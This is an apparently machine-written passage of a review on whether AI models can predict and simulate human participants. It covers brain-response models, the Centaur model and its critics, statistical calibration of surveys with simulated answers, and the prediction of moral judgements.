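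In the MICrONS project, researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one mouse, then sliced up that part of its brain to map the cells and their connections under an electron microscope. Wang and colleagues fitted their model to the recordings, so researchers can still simulate new experiments on those neurons. The model predicted held-out responses to natural videos well, with scores between 0.58 and 0.76. Its predictions for new kinds of stimulus can no longer be tested in that mouse, so confidence in them has to come from the other mice.

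Rare stimuli remain a problem even when the subject is available, because each test covers only the kinds of stimulus presented. Tuckute and colleagues' model succeeded with unusual sentences from existing text but failed to lower activity with altered ones. Randomly sampling existing stimuli doesn't solve this, because gradient ascent produces stimuli that no collection contains.

Predictions for a group may also be wrong for an individual. Tuckute and colleagues suggest that sentences with strong predicted responses could help surgeons locate a patient's language areas quickly before an operation. The sentences would have to work for that patient, not just on average across a group. Fitting the model to the individual helps, but it requires scanning each person whose responses the model will predict. With up to an hour of scans from each new person, d'Ascoli and colleagues' model predicted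 that person's responses two to four times as well as a simple linear model trained on the same person's data.

Closed-loop tests change what the subject sees or reads, so they test the causal effects of the stimulus. They give no evidence about what would happen if a drug, an injury or an electrode changed the brain itself. Damage to a real brain area can affect the areas that receive signals from it, but TRIBE v2 uses a shared set of features to predict the activity of each point on the cortex separately, so deleting its prediction for the face area would leave its predictions for every other area unchanged. To simulate such damage, researchers would need a model of the connections between areas, and they would have to test it against brains in which those connections had changed.

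The most detailed checks come from animals, because recording thousands of single neurons usually requires opening the skull. A result found in mouse neurons still has to be shown to hold in people. Researchers can compare the species where both kinds of data exist, but functional MRI combines the activity of many neurons and is too slow to follow their firing. No animal can stand in for humans in studies of language. Tuckute and colleagues suggest adding recordings from electrodes inside the human skull, which would show how the brain's response develops word by word.

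## Whether a model that predicts people explains them

Psychologists use participants' answers in experiments to find out how the mind works. A network could predict every answer correctly without showing how people arrive at it. The most prominent test case is Centaur. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a step towards a single theory of human thought. Critics dispute both how well it predicts people and whether better predictions would explain anything.

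### How Binz and colleagues trained and tested Centaur

Binz and colleagues collected data from 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices, and rewrote each participant's session as text to create a dataset called Psych-101. In one experiment, people repeatedly choose between two slot machines. The text gives the instructions, then a line for each choice showing the button pressed and the points won or lost. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to predict each button press from everything before it, including the person's earlier choices.

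They scored the predictions by averaging −ln *p* over the choices, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the button the person pressed. Lower scores are better. A model that gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 to the buttons pressed in two choices scores (0.22 + 0.69)/2 ≈ 0.46, while guessing at random between two buttons scores 0.69.

The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. They also tested it on experiments outside the collection, including a familiar game about spaceships retold with magic carpets, a slot-machine game with three machines instead of two, and logic questions based on the US law school admission test.

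| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third slot machine | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

The specialised models are formulas that psychologists wrote for particular tasks, such as learning from rewards. With new participants, Centaur beat them in all but one experiment. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that this comparison puts the formulas at a disadvantage, because psychologists usually fit them to one person's choices and test them on other choices by the same person. The large win with three slot machines is also partly due to how poorly the formula predicted choices after the change, where random guessing would score 1.10.

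Binz and colleagues then used Centaur's internal activity to predict brain scans of 94 people playing the carpet game or an abstract version of it. This activity predicted the scans better than Llama's did, although nobody had trained Centaur on brain data. But for people reading sentences in a scanner, fine-tuning raised the correlation by only 0.007 on average, and the improvement was not significant at any layer.

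### Predicting from earlier choices

People's choices in these experiments often follow habits. If a participant repeats her last choice 90% of the time, a model that has learned only this habit, without any information about the task, will score 0.33, far better than guessing. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) found that much of Centaur's advantage came from such patterns. Centaur beat the specialised formulas even when the researchers removed the task from the prompt, but on other tasks it did worse than the formulas without the earlier choices in the prompt.

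In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had predicted people best. They deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J. Centaur still predicted people better than the specialised formulas on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or false, and on two tasks when it had only the choices. But each change made its predictions significantly worse, so the original text had contributed to them.

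Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions. Live Science asked Binz's team about the findings for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had received no response by publication. The article quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who thinks the tests shift the burden of proof without refuting the wider research programme.

The order to output J is a questionable test of prediction, because Centaur is trained to predict what the recorded person pressed. If that person has been pressing both buttons, their earlier presses are a better guide to the next one than the order is. The result matters much more for simulated experiments, because researchers often change the instructions to see how behaviour changes. A model that relies mainly on earlier choices may miss the effect of new instructions.

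Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, offer the best evidence that the models don't just use a simple shortcut. They trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and removed different parts of the prompts in more than 25 experiments. When they replaced what participants had seen and the results of their choices with generic placeholders, but kept the sentences and the earlier choices, the models lost 75.7% of what they had learned and did worse than chance. Participants' habits alone therefore can't account for the models' accuracy. However, the figure probably overstates how much the models depended on the missing details. A model that merely lacked information could still guess at chance level, so the unfamiliar wording may also have misled them.

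### Simulating a whole session

All of these scores come from predicting one choice at a time, with the person's real earlier choices in the prompt. A researcher who wants to replace the participant has no such record and has to put the model's own choices in the prompt instead, so an early error can affect every later choice.

Suppose a participant chooses the left slot machine 55 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and then chooses the right one 45 times. The rule "repeat the last choice" correctly predicts 98 of her last 99 choices. But a simulated participant that starts with the left machine and follows this rule will never switch.

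Namazova and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in Centaur. In their game, one machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 choices the machines swapped payout rates. Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama did, but when it played a whole session itself, it adapted less well to the swap, and in some runs it never adapted. A standard learning formula, not people, generated the choices Centaur had to match, so the test shows a difference between prediction and simulation but doesn't measure how far Centaur is from human players.

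Their second game, the horizon task, did use human data. People choose between two machines either once or six times, and they try the less familiar machine more often when they have more choices left. Centaur's simulated sessions did not reproduce this effect, although the game was in its training data.

Binz and colleagues had simulated the same game and reported success. Centaur earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options about as much. Namazova and colleagues instead looked at how choices changed as the session went on. A simulated player can match the human score while making its good choices at different times than people do. Psychologists designed the game to reveal how choices change over a session, so the average score is the weaker test.

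In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, participants must discover a hidden rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Psych-101 does not include this test. Centaur made many more errors than people, both by sticking to old rules and by losing track of correct ones.

### Superhuman memory and unfamiliar experiments

Bowers, the critic of vision benchmarks mentioned earlier, and colleagues tested Centaur. The model recalled up to 256 digits, while people usually remember about seven, and the researchers could prompt it to give reaction times of one millisecond, according to Cathleen O'Grady's news report for *Science*, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025). Bowers and colleagues argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that the model lacks the most basic limits of human thought.

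The memory result is surprising because Psych-101 contains experiments on remembering digits, and Centaur predicted those participants better than a specialised formula did. Those participants probably saw much shorter lists. A network can learn how people do on short lists without acquiring the limit that makes them fail on long ones. For a researcher planning a memory experiment, the memory result is a failure of prediction, whatever she thinks about theories of the mind.

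Centaur also did worse than GPT-4.1 when Peng and colleagues used it to make digital twins. A likely reason is that Psych-101 contains little about who the participants were. Binz and colleagues acknowledge this gap and hope to add details such as age and personality, so that later models can capture how individuals differ.

Oh and Gobet measured how much training on Psych-101 helps with other experiments. On Psych-101 itself, all 14 of their fine-tuned models beat the best ordinary language model in the study, which had 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). On 18 experiments from a newer collection, only three of the 14 did. Size mattered little for familiar experiments, where a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur, which has 70 billion, but larger models were clearly better on new ones. These results count against the claim that Centaur can simulate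 behaviour in any experiment that can be put into words. They also suggest that a larger model or a wider range of training experiments may improve predictions.

### From prediction to mechanism

Suppose future models overcome all these failures. Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin explain in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023) why that would still not establish that a network works as people do. They object to arguments of this form:

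- If the model shares the human mechanism, it will predict people well.
- It predicts people well.
- So it shares the human mechanism.

The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Two pupils may both say that three sevens are 21, one from memory and the other by adding. Their answers don't show which pupil used which method. The same objection applies to Centaur's match with brain scans, because that is also prediction. In an article excerpted by the Lifeboat Foundation, Guest compares Centaur to a calculator, which predicts a mathematician's answers to sums but doesn't explain how people add.

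If any model that shares the human mechanism must predict human behavior well, it follows that a model that predicts badly does not share that mechanism. In practice, researchers also have to rule out faults in the test, such as a misleading translation of the experiment into text.

Good predictions can still be evidence of a shared mechanism, even though they don't prove it. How strong the evidence is depends on how easily a model with a different mechanism could have made the same predictions:

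odds after the test = odds before × P(success | same mechanism) / P(success | different mechanism)

Suppose a psychologist initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model shares some human mechanism, and any model that shares it is certain to pass a test. If 80% of models with other mechanisms would also pass, a pass raises her estimate only to about 12%. If only 5% of them would pass, it raises her estimate to about 69%.

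This is why Bowers and colleagues complain that Centaur has not faced severe tests. Many mechanisms can predict the next choice in a repetitive game. A severe test would use an experiment for which rival theories predict different results. To find out how the two pupils multiply, a teacher could ask for 17 times 7, which few people have memorised, or time their answers as the numbers grow.

Researchers can also study what happens inside the network. Binz and colleagues suggest using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler features that people may be able to interpret. If researchers found a feature that resembles working memory, they could test the resemblance further by weakening the feature, recording which errors appear in the simulated choices, and checking whether people make the same errors when a second task occupies their memory. They would also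 have to find the same result in other networks, because equally accurate brain models can differ internally.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026), in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality*, doubt that any amount of accuracy would make Centaur a general model of the mind. They argue that a person remembers things in a memory experiment and gambles in a gambling experiment, while Centaur continues a story about somebody in an experiment in both cases. They therefore count its 160 experiments as a single task with different opening text.

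Orr and colleagues' conclusion depends on their definition of a task, which includes the procedure used to carry it out. Under that definition, a network that always predicts the next piece of text performs only one task, however well it predicts, so no experimental result could change their conclusion. They acknowledge that the argument doesn't count against using Centaur for forecasts. It does help explain Liu and Ding's results, because an instruction to press J has little effect on a system that is continuing a story about someone who didn't follow it.

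*LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research* (Flórez Sánchez, 2025) uses the philosophical term "reliabilism" for the view that a record of accurate predictions is enough to justify using a model nobody understands. It contrasts this with the view that the justification must also cover how the model works. A reliabilist can reasonably use an opaque model to choose between two experimental designs if the model has predicted similar experiments well, but that record is not enough to support a claim about how people think.

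### Using predictions to find a better theory

An opaque model can still help researchers discover an explanation. Binz and colleagues demonstrate this with an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts had rated them positively. The experts' accuracy ranged from 60% to 90%.

They first used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to generate a possible explanation of the data: people pick the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the best expert. The researchers turned this into a formula, which described people's choices better than the three strategies in the original study. They measured fit with the Akaike information criterion, a score that rises with poor predictions and extra parameters, so lower is better. The formula scored 181.7, and Centaur scored 72.5.

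The gap meant that the formula was missing some predictable choices, so the researchers looked for ones that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. In one, the best and worst experts rated product A positively, and everyone except the best expert rated product B positively. The formula predicted B because B had three positive ratings and A had two, but the participant chose A. All the missed choices followed this pattern. People apparently weighed the number of positive ratings against the quality of the experts, rather than using expert quality only to break ties. A revised formula that averaged the two considerations scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

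The explanation here is the revised formula, which anyone can read and test. Binz and colleagues used Centaur to find where the first version went wrong. Success with new participants would be more convincing than the revised formula's fit to the choices they had already seen when they revised it.

Other networks have served the same purpose. Oh and Gobet describe one that Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) trained on 82.8 million moves in the game 4-in-a-row. The researchers used it to find systematic errors in a theory of how people plan. They could not have found these errors in the raw data alone. Oh and Gobet recommend using models like Centaur in this way, to estimate the noise ceiling and so how much a theory could still improve. They trust these estimates only for the kinds of experiment in Psych-101.

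### Networks that show why a trait exists

Nancy Kanwisher, Meenakshi Khosla and Katharina Dobs defend a different use of networks in *Using artificial neural networks to ask 'why' questions of minds and brains* (2023). Psychologists can describe a human trait in detail without knowing why people have it. If a network trained on a task develops the same trait without anyone building it in, the demands of that task may explain why people have it.

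The main example is the face-inversion effect. People are much worse at recognising faces upside down, but inversion causes less trouble with most other objects. Many researchers took this as evidence that the brain handles faces in a special way. Another possible explanation is that anyone who learns to tell apart many similar things, nearly always seen upright, will have the same difficulty.

Dobs, Kanwisher and colleagues tested this in *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks optimized for face recognition* (2023). Networks that had learned to identify individual faces showed the inversion effect. Networks that had learned to recognise objects did not, even after extra training to detect faces. Seeing many faces was therefore not enough to produce the effect, and the networks had to learn whose faces they were. A network trained to distinguish car models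 did worse on upside-down cars, and networks trained on upside-down faces did worse on upright ones.

This argument avoids the mistake that Guest and Martin describe, which is to infer a shared mechanism from matching behaviour. The researchers ran an ordinary controlled experiment on networks, varying the training task and observing which tasks produced the effect. The experiment shows that learning to identify upright faces can produce an inversion effect without any machinery designed for faces.

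Even if the experiment identifies the cause of the effect in the network, the effect could have a different cause in humans. The experiment also can't show whether the human brain adapted to faces during evolution or during each person's childhood, because training a network could correspond to either. Comparing adults who grew up seeing very different numbers of faces, for example, could help to distinguish these possibilities. Retrained copies of the same network sometimes behave differently, as copies of PredNet did with the Rotating Snakes illusion, so researchers should train several before drawing a conclusion.

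Researchers can't use Centaur to find out why people make the choices they do. It was trained on human choices, so if it avoids risks as people do, the simplest explanation is that it learned to copy them. To study why people avoid risks, a researcher would need a network trained on the problems people face and not on their solutions.

### Illusions of generalisability

Other critics worry about the effect on psychology if many researchers adopt such models. In *AI Surrogates and illusions of generalizability in cognitive science* (2025), the psychologist Molly Crockett and the anthropologist Lisa Messeri address the hope that simulated participants will let researchers study more kinds of people in more situations. Psychologists have long drawn conclusions about humanity from narrow samples and artificial tasks. Crockett and Messeri warn that simulations may make this habit worse by leading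 researchers to believe that their findings apply more widely than they do.

Suppose a psychologist finds an effect in American students and then repeats the experiment with a model playing personas from 50 countries. If the model learned mostly from Western sources, it may apply a Western pattern to every persona and so produce the effect in all of them. Her 50 apparent replications would then provide no new evidence about anyone outside the original sample.

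Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 is strongly biased towards people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. It also leaves out experiments that can't be turned into text. Messeri and Crockett's *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) describes a related "illusion of exploratory breadth". Researchers who rely on an AI tool may think they are considering every hypothesis when they are considering only those the tool can test. A psychologist who used only Centaur would probably run fewer studies of touch, movement or conversation.

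The first concern is partly about accuracy, which researchers can check by running the same experiment on people from some of the 50 countries. The second is about which questions psychologists ask, so it would remain even if every prediction were correct.

### Lin's six fallacies

Lin lists six mistakes in *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*. The list brings together objections that would worry anyone who needs an accurate forecast and others that matter only for explanation:

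| Fallacy | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|
| Equating the prediction of text with human intelligence | Explanation |
| Treating a language model as the average human | Prediction, because errors differ between groups |
| Interpreting a match with people as an explanation of them | Explanation |
| Attributing human qualities to AI systems | Mainly explanation, but also prediction if a researcher assumes human limits on memory |
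| Treating identities as if all members of a group were alike | Prediction, because real members vary more |
| Substituting model data for human evidence | Both, because nobody would discover the errors |

Lin separates functional equivalence, in which a model and a person give the same outputs, from mechanistic equivalence, in which the same process produces them. A pollster needs only functional equivalence, and only for the questions in the poll. The two are harder to separate in experiments, because a model with a different mechanism may match people under familiar conditions and fail when something changes, as Centaur apparently did with long lists of digits. Evidence about mechanism can therefore help a forecaster judge whether a model will still match people under new conditions.

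Lin also distinguishes technical limitations, which engineers can address, from conceptual ones, which come from fundamental differences between statistical and biological intelligence. Better training might give a model a human memory span or make it respond to new instructions. That would make it more useful for planning experiments, which Lin supports if researchers check the outputs against human data. But the model's good predictions still wouldn't prove that it shares a mechanism with people.

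## Combining a small human sample with many simulated answers

Calibration uses human answers to correct an estimate based partly on simulated ones. Researchers can trust the corrected estimate even if the model is badly wrong, but that estimate may be hardly more precise than one based on the human answers alone.

### Correcting an average

Suppose a city asks 400 randomly chosen residents whether they support a new tram line, and 52% say yes. A language model given a persona prompt for each of these 400 people says yes for 60% of them. The city then has the model answer for 100,000 other residents, using details from a census, and it says yes for 63%. Prediction-powered inference, a common method of calibration, combines the three figures:

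estimate = human mean − λ × (model mean on the human sample − model mean on the large sample)

λ sets how much weight the model's answers get. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 0.52 − 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.63) = 0.535, or 53.5%.

The model overstates support by about eight points, but this error is in both model means, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The three-point difference between them suggests that the 400 residents happen to include slightly too few of the kinds of people who say yes, so the estimate should be a little higher than 52%. If both samples come from the same population, the difference between the model means is due to chance and would average zero over many surveys, so the correction adds no bias for any fixed λ.

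The new information comes from the census, which shows what kinds of people live in the city. Running the model a thousand more times on the same 400 personas would not add any.

Survey statisticians have long used corrections of this kind. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) traces the method to the classical difference estimator. The correction also works for regression coefficients if the researcher applies it to the averages that define the coefficient. This removes the bias caused by errors that differ between groups, as in the earlier example of donations and political party.

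### Choosing the weight

With λ at 0, the researcher ignores the model, and with λ at 1, she uses its answers in full. The original version of prediction-powered inference always used 1, which could make the result less precise than the human answers alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this by choosing the λ that gives the estimate the smallest variance. For *n* human answers *y* and *N* additional simulated answers *ŷ*, the variance is

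λ² Var(*ŷ*)/*N* + Var(*y* − λ*ŷ*)/*n*

and it is smallest when

λ = Cov(*y*, *ŷ*) / [Var(*ŷ*) × (1 + *n*/*N*)]

The researcher estimates the covariance from the people who answered the question themselves. If the model's answers are unrelated to theirs, the covariance is close to zero, so λ is too, and the estimate is almost the same as the human mean.

This protection is weaker in small samples because chance has more effect on the choice of λ. The measured correlation between people's answers and those of a useless model is typically about 0.14 from zero with 50 people and 0.014 with 5,000. With 50 people, λ can therefore be far enough from zero to add some noise to the estimate.

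Fixing λ at 1 is much riskier. Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, show that if the model's answers vary as much as people's and correlate with them at *r*, the variance is 2(1 − *r*) times what it is with human answers alone. The model therefore reduces the variance only if the correlation exceeds 0.5. At a correlation of 0.20, the variance is 1.6 times as large, which is equivalent to losing more than a third of the human sample.

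### How much the model can add

The effective sample size is the number of human answers that would give the same precision without the model. With the best λ, it is

*n* / (1 − *r*²/(1 + *n*/*N*))

The table shows the resulting increase over the human sample:

| Correlation between model and people | As many simulated answers as human ones | Ten times as many | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2% | 4% | 4% |
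| 0.40 | 9% | 17% | 19% |
| 0.60 | 22% | 49% | 56% |
| 0.80 | 47% | 139% | 178% |

Peng and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.20 for digital twins. At that correlation, adding simulated answers would make the city's 400 human answers as precise as a sample of at most 417, and the margin of error would fall from 4.9 points to 4.8. Simulated answers are cheap, but a better model would help far more than adding more of them beyond about ten per human answer, which makes little difference.

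A model adds nothing if it can't tell supporters from opponents, even if its average is right. A model that is ten points too high for every group may still be useful. This complicates planning for a company that has to divide a fixed number of human answers among many questions, because it can't measure how well the model distinguishes between respondents until people have answered. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) gives the example of a survey that asks whether people would pay $4 more for an oat-milk latte and whether gas stoves should be banned. The model may distinguish between respondents well on one question and badly on the other.

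### Measured gains in surveys

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) call their version of the method a mixed subjects design. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska's team added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, which raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. If the formula for an average applied, this would imply a correlation of about 0.35 between simulated and human decisions. It would also mean that even unlimited simulated decisions would have raised the effective sample size to only about 11,400.

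Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, estimated people's average daily calorie intake and their average answers to two Pew questions. They simulated the answers in four ways with four language models, including GPT-4o mini. Without correction, the average error was between 35% and 86% of the true value, depending on the method. With 100 human answers and a tuned λ, it was between 3% and 5%. The average λ was 0.3 or less in all three cases, so most of the improvement came from the human answers rather than the model.

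The largest gain in effective sample size was 14%, for calorie intake, with personas based on what the same people had reported eating on another day. The other combinations of method and question gained between 1% and 6%. With λ fixed at 1, the effective sample size fell for every combination, by between 14% and 73%.

Wei and Zhu tested newer models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 83 questions from two large American surveys. For the large sample, they used more than three million records from the American Community Survey. On average, the best language-model method increased the effective sample size by 2.8% for opinion questions and 2.6% for health questions. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier years of the same surveys did better, with gains of 7.5% and 12.2%. Gains were usually smaller for regression coefficients than for averages.

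A language model has an advantage when a question is new, because it can predict answers without training on earlier ones. GPT-5-mini's predictions of how people rated their own health correlated with their actual ratings at 0.44. A conventional model reached 0.33 after training on 100 people's answers and 0.46 after training on 1,000.

Better models should increase these gains, though only up to the noise ceiling, as Hullman and colleagues point out. Giving the model more information about each person may also help, but the researcher then needs the same information for everyone in the large sample. Two-hour interviews with 400 people would not be enough, because the researcher would also have to interview everyone the model simulates. This approach is most practical for a company that already holds long records on a large panel.

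### Randomised experiments

A researcher can estimate a treatment effect by correcting the averages in the treatment and control groups, then subtracting one from the other. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, study experiments in which a model predicts every participant's answer but only some participants give their own. They derive several ways of combining the predictions with the human answers that keep the estimated effect unbiased even in small samples, if the design meets certain conditions.

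One of these methods uses a separate λ for each group, because a model may predict ordinary answers better than reactions to an unusual message. Another has the model predict each simulated person's answer both with and without the message, then uses the difference. People who score high without the message usually score high with it, so subtracting one prediction from the other removes much of the variation between people. If the two predictions have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, their difference has half the variance it would have if they were uncorrelated.

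In *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026), a guide to their software, van Loon and Kanopka plan an experiment with a budget of $5,000. A human answer costs $5 and a simulated answer costs one cent. Spending the whole budget on people would buy 1,000 answers. The software instead recommends 970 people and 7,500 simulated participants, which together are as informative as about 1,900 people.

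This example is much more favourable than the results above. Its data are invented, and its predictions correlate with the human answers at about 0.77 in the treatment group and 0.64 in the control group. With a correlation of 0.20, the best split of the same budget would give an estimate of a simple average only about as precise as one from 1,020 people.

Arbour and colleagues found much lower correlations in two experiments with participants from the Twin-2K-500 project. The experiments tested whether people were more likely to agree to organ donation or green energy when they had to opt out rather than opt in. Predictions from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 correlated with people's choices at 0.13 for organ donation and 0.37 for green energy. Arbour and colleagues included the predictions in an ordinary regression, which estimates how much weight to give them. This reduced the variance of the estimated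 treatment effect by 2.1% for organ donation and 13.7% for green energy. The green energy reduction is equivalent to adding about 16% more participants.

They also compared each participant's choice with the twin's predicted choice under the other condition, without correction. The estimated effects were −28 percentage points for organ donation and −20 for green energy, compared with +4 and +25 in the human data. A researcher relying on this comparison would have concluded that opt-out defaults make people less likely to agree.

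Simpler data may provide most of the benefit. In an experiment on an online platform's search results, Arbour and colleagues reduced the variance by 1.3% with a language model's predictions and by 15.5% with data on each user's behavior before the experiment. Using both reduced it by 16.4%. *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* reports larger gains from combining several models' predictions, equivalent to needing up to 20% fewer participants.

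### Two other corrections

Design-based supervised learning, the method of Egami and colleagues, starts with the model's average and subtracts the error measured on the human sample. Its simplest form gives a tram estimate of 0.63 − (0.60 − 0.52) = 0.55, the same as prediction-powered inference with λ at 1. The researcher has to know each person's chance of being asked, but these chances can differ. If the city interviews one in 100 older residents and one in 200 younger ones, it counts each younger resident's error twice. The city can therefore interview more of the people for whom it expects the model to be least accurate. But a poor model can make the estimate less precise, as it did for Krsteski and colleagues when they fixed λ at 1.

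Plug-in correction, which Ludwig and colleagues propose, adjusts the simulated answers before the analysis. The researcher uses the human sample to estimate how the model's error varies with people's characteristics. If the model overstates support by 12 points among residents under 40 and by 4 points among older ones, she subtracts the matching amount from each group's simulated answers. This works only if she describes the error accurately. If the error also depends on car ownership and she leaves that out, a comparison of car owners with other residents may still be wrong.

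### What calibration requires

The human sample and the large sample must represent the same population, after weighting if necessary. If the 400 residents were volunteers with strong feelings about trams, a model given only their age and income couldn't detect the problem. Wei and Zhu warn that prediction-powered inference does not remove the bias that arises when people who refuse to take part differ from those who agree. Personas invented by a language model are suitable for the large sample only if their traits match those of the real population.

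The researcher must not train the model on the human answers she uses to correct it. If the model has memorised the 400 residents' answers, its mean for them will be 0.52, and it will seem to make no errors. If its mean for everyone else is still 0.63, the estimate with λ at 1 will be 0.52 − (0.52 − 0.63) = 0.63, and the whole error will remain. Hullman and colleagues note that this condition is less strict than the ban on leakage when simulated answers replace human ones. The model may have seen the question before, as long as it hasn't seen these people's answers.

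A researcher who also wants to fine-tune the model therefore has to divide her human data between fine-tuning and correction. When Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 human answers, the error was lowest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction.

The human sample must also be large enough to measure the model's error, both overall and in any group the researcher wants to study separately. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one overall correction to their calorie estimates, the error fell in six of the seven groups they checked but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% among women.

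Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with enough human data to meet these requirements would be just as happy without the model. In a survey of 400 people, a 4% gain is equivalent to 17 more interviews, which may be cheaper than setting up and checking the simulation. A small pilot can't show whether the gain will be larger. If a pilot with 100 people finds a correlation of 0.20, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.38, which corresponds to a gain of 0% to 17%.

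Calibration is more worthwhile when each participant is expensive or the survey is very large. Wei and Zhu used a health survey with about 78,000 respondents, so the average gain of 12.2% from conventional models was equivalent to roughly 9,500 extra interviews. The average gain of 2.6% from language models would still be equivalent to about 2,000.

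## Predicting moral judgements and values

A prediction about people's values can concern several different things. Suppose a hospital has one kidney for two patients, and one of them became ill partly through heavy drinking. A model could have any of four targets:

| Target | In the kidney case | Can human data check it? |
|---|---|---|
| What people say is right | Whether they call it fair to count the drinking against the patient | Yes, by asking them |
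| What people choose | Who gets the kidney when they have to decide | Yes, by observing decisions, although most studies use imaginary ones |
| What people would endorse after reflection | What they would say if they knew all the facts and had considered every argument | Only in part, by asking again after a short period of reflection |
| What is right | Who ought to get the kidney | No |

Human data can't settle what is right, because surveys record only what people believe. Many societies once accepted slavery, and a perfect forecast of their answers would have been a poor guide to whether slavery was right. Some philosophers define the right answer as the one people would agree on after ideal reflection. This definition merges the last two targets but doesn't make either easier to observe.

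### Ratings of moral scenarios

Most tests of models concern what people say. In a 2023 study, Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate the morality of 464 scenarios, from yelling at a waiter to seriously harming someone. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with people's average ratings.

A correlation this high is easier to reach than it seems, because the scenarios range from clearly good to clearly bad. Suppose people's average ratings, on a scale from −4 to 4, centre on 3 for half of the scenarios and on −3 for the other half, with a standard deviation of 1 within each half. A model that only labelled each scenario good or bad, without distinguishing between scenarios in the same half, would reach a correlation of 3/√(3² + 1²) ≈ 0.95.

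Familiar wording may also have helped the models. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed the meaning of 30 of the scenarios by altering a few words in each. In one, a man who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him". The ratings of four models correlated with those of Americans at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but at 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones, with Centaur at 0.61. People's average rating of the beard scenario rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82.

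None of the four models is current, and newer ones probably process odd sentences more accurately. The models may also have processed "shave" as a misprint, although the instructions said that strange wording was not an error. Even so, the near-perfect match on the original scenarios did not indicate what would happen when the wording changed.

Averages also hide disagreement. People gave the execution of surrendering enemy troops an average rating of −2.49, with a standard deviation of 2.37. On this scale, that means at least 5% of participants rated the execution above zero. GPT-4o-mini answered −4 all ten times. A correlation between averages doesn't show whether a model reproduces such a minority. The match between models and people can also be much weaker for single decisions, as it was for Broska and colleagues' moral dilemmas.

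Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi, a model specifically for moral judgement, on a large collection of situations that crowdworkers had judged. They introduced it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) and published a later account in 2025. According to Schröder and colleagues, Delphi substantially outperformed GPT-4 and adjusted to subtle changes of context, but it inherited biases and cultural limitations from its training data. Jiang and colleagues recommended combining such models with systems that represent moral theories explicitly.

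Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, which studies what people judge to be right. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) replied that Delphi was a model of normative ethics, which concerns what is right, because it generalised from individual judgements to verdicts on new cases. If Delphi labels a new situation "wrong", a user can take this as a forecast that people would call it wrong or as advice that it is wrong. Collecting more human judgements can test whether the forecast is accurate, but not whether the situation is wrong.

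### From judgements to decisions

A model can agree with people about who is to blame and still make a different decision. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, gave 12 language models kidney transplant scenarios from an earlier study of people. In each, two patients need the same kidney, and one has harmed their own health, for example by smoking or drinking heavily. Seven models answered both with and without extended reasoning, giving 19 configurations in total.

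The models judged responsibility much as people did. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models rated the patient's responsibility for the harmful behaviour at 4.43 on average, and people rated it at 4.42. If the patient had stopped the behaviour after the diagnosis, both models and people rated the patient less responsible mainly for the illness and for missing out on the kidney, not for the behaviour itself.

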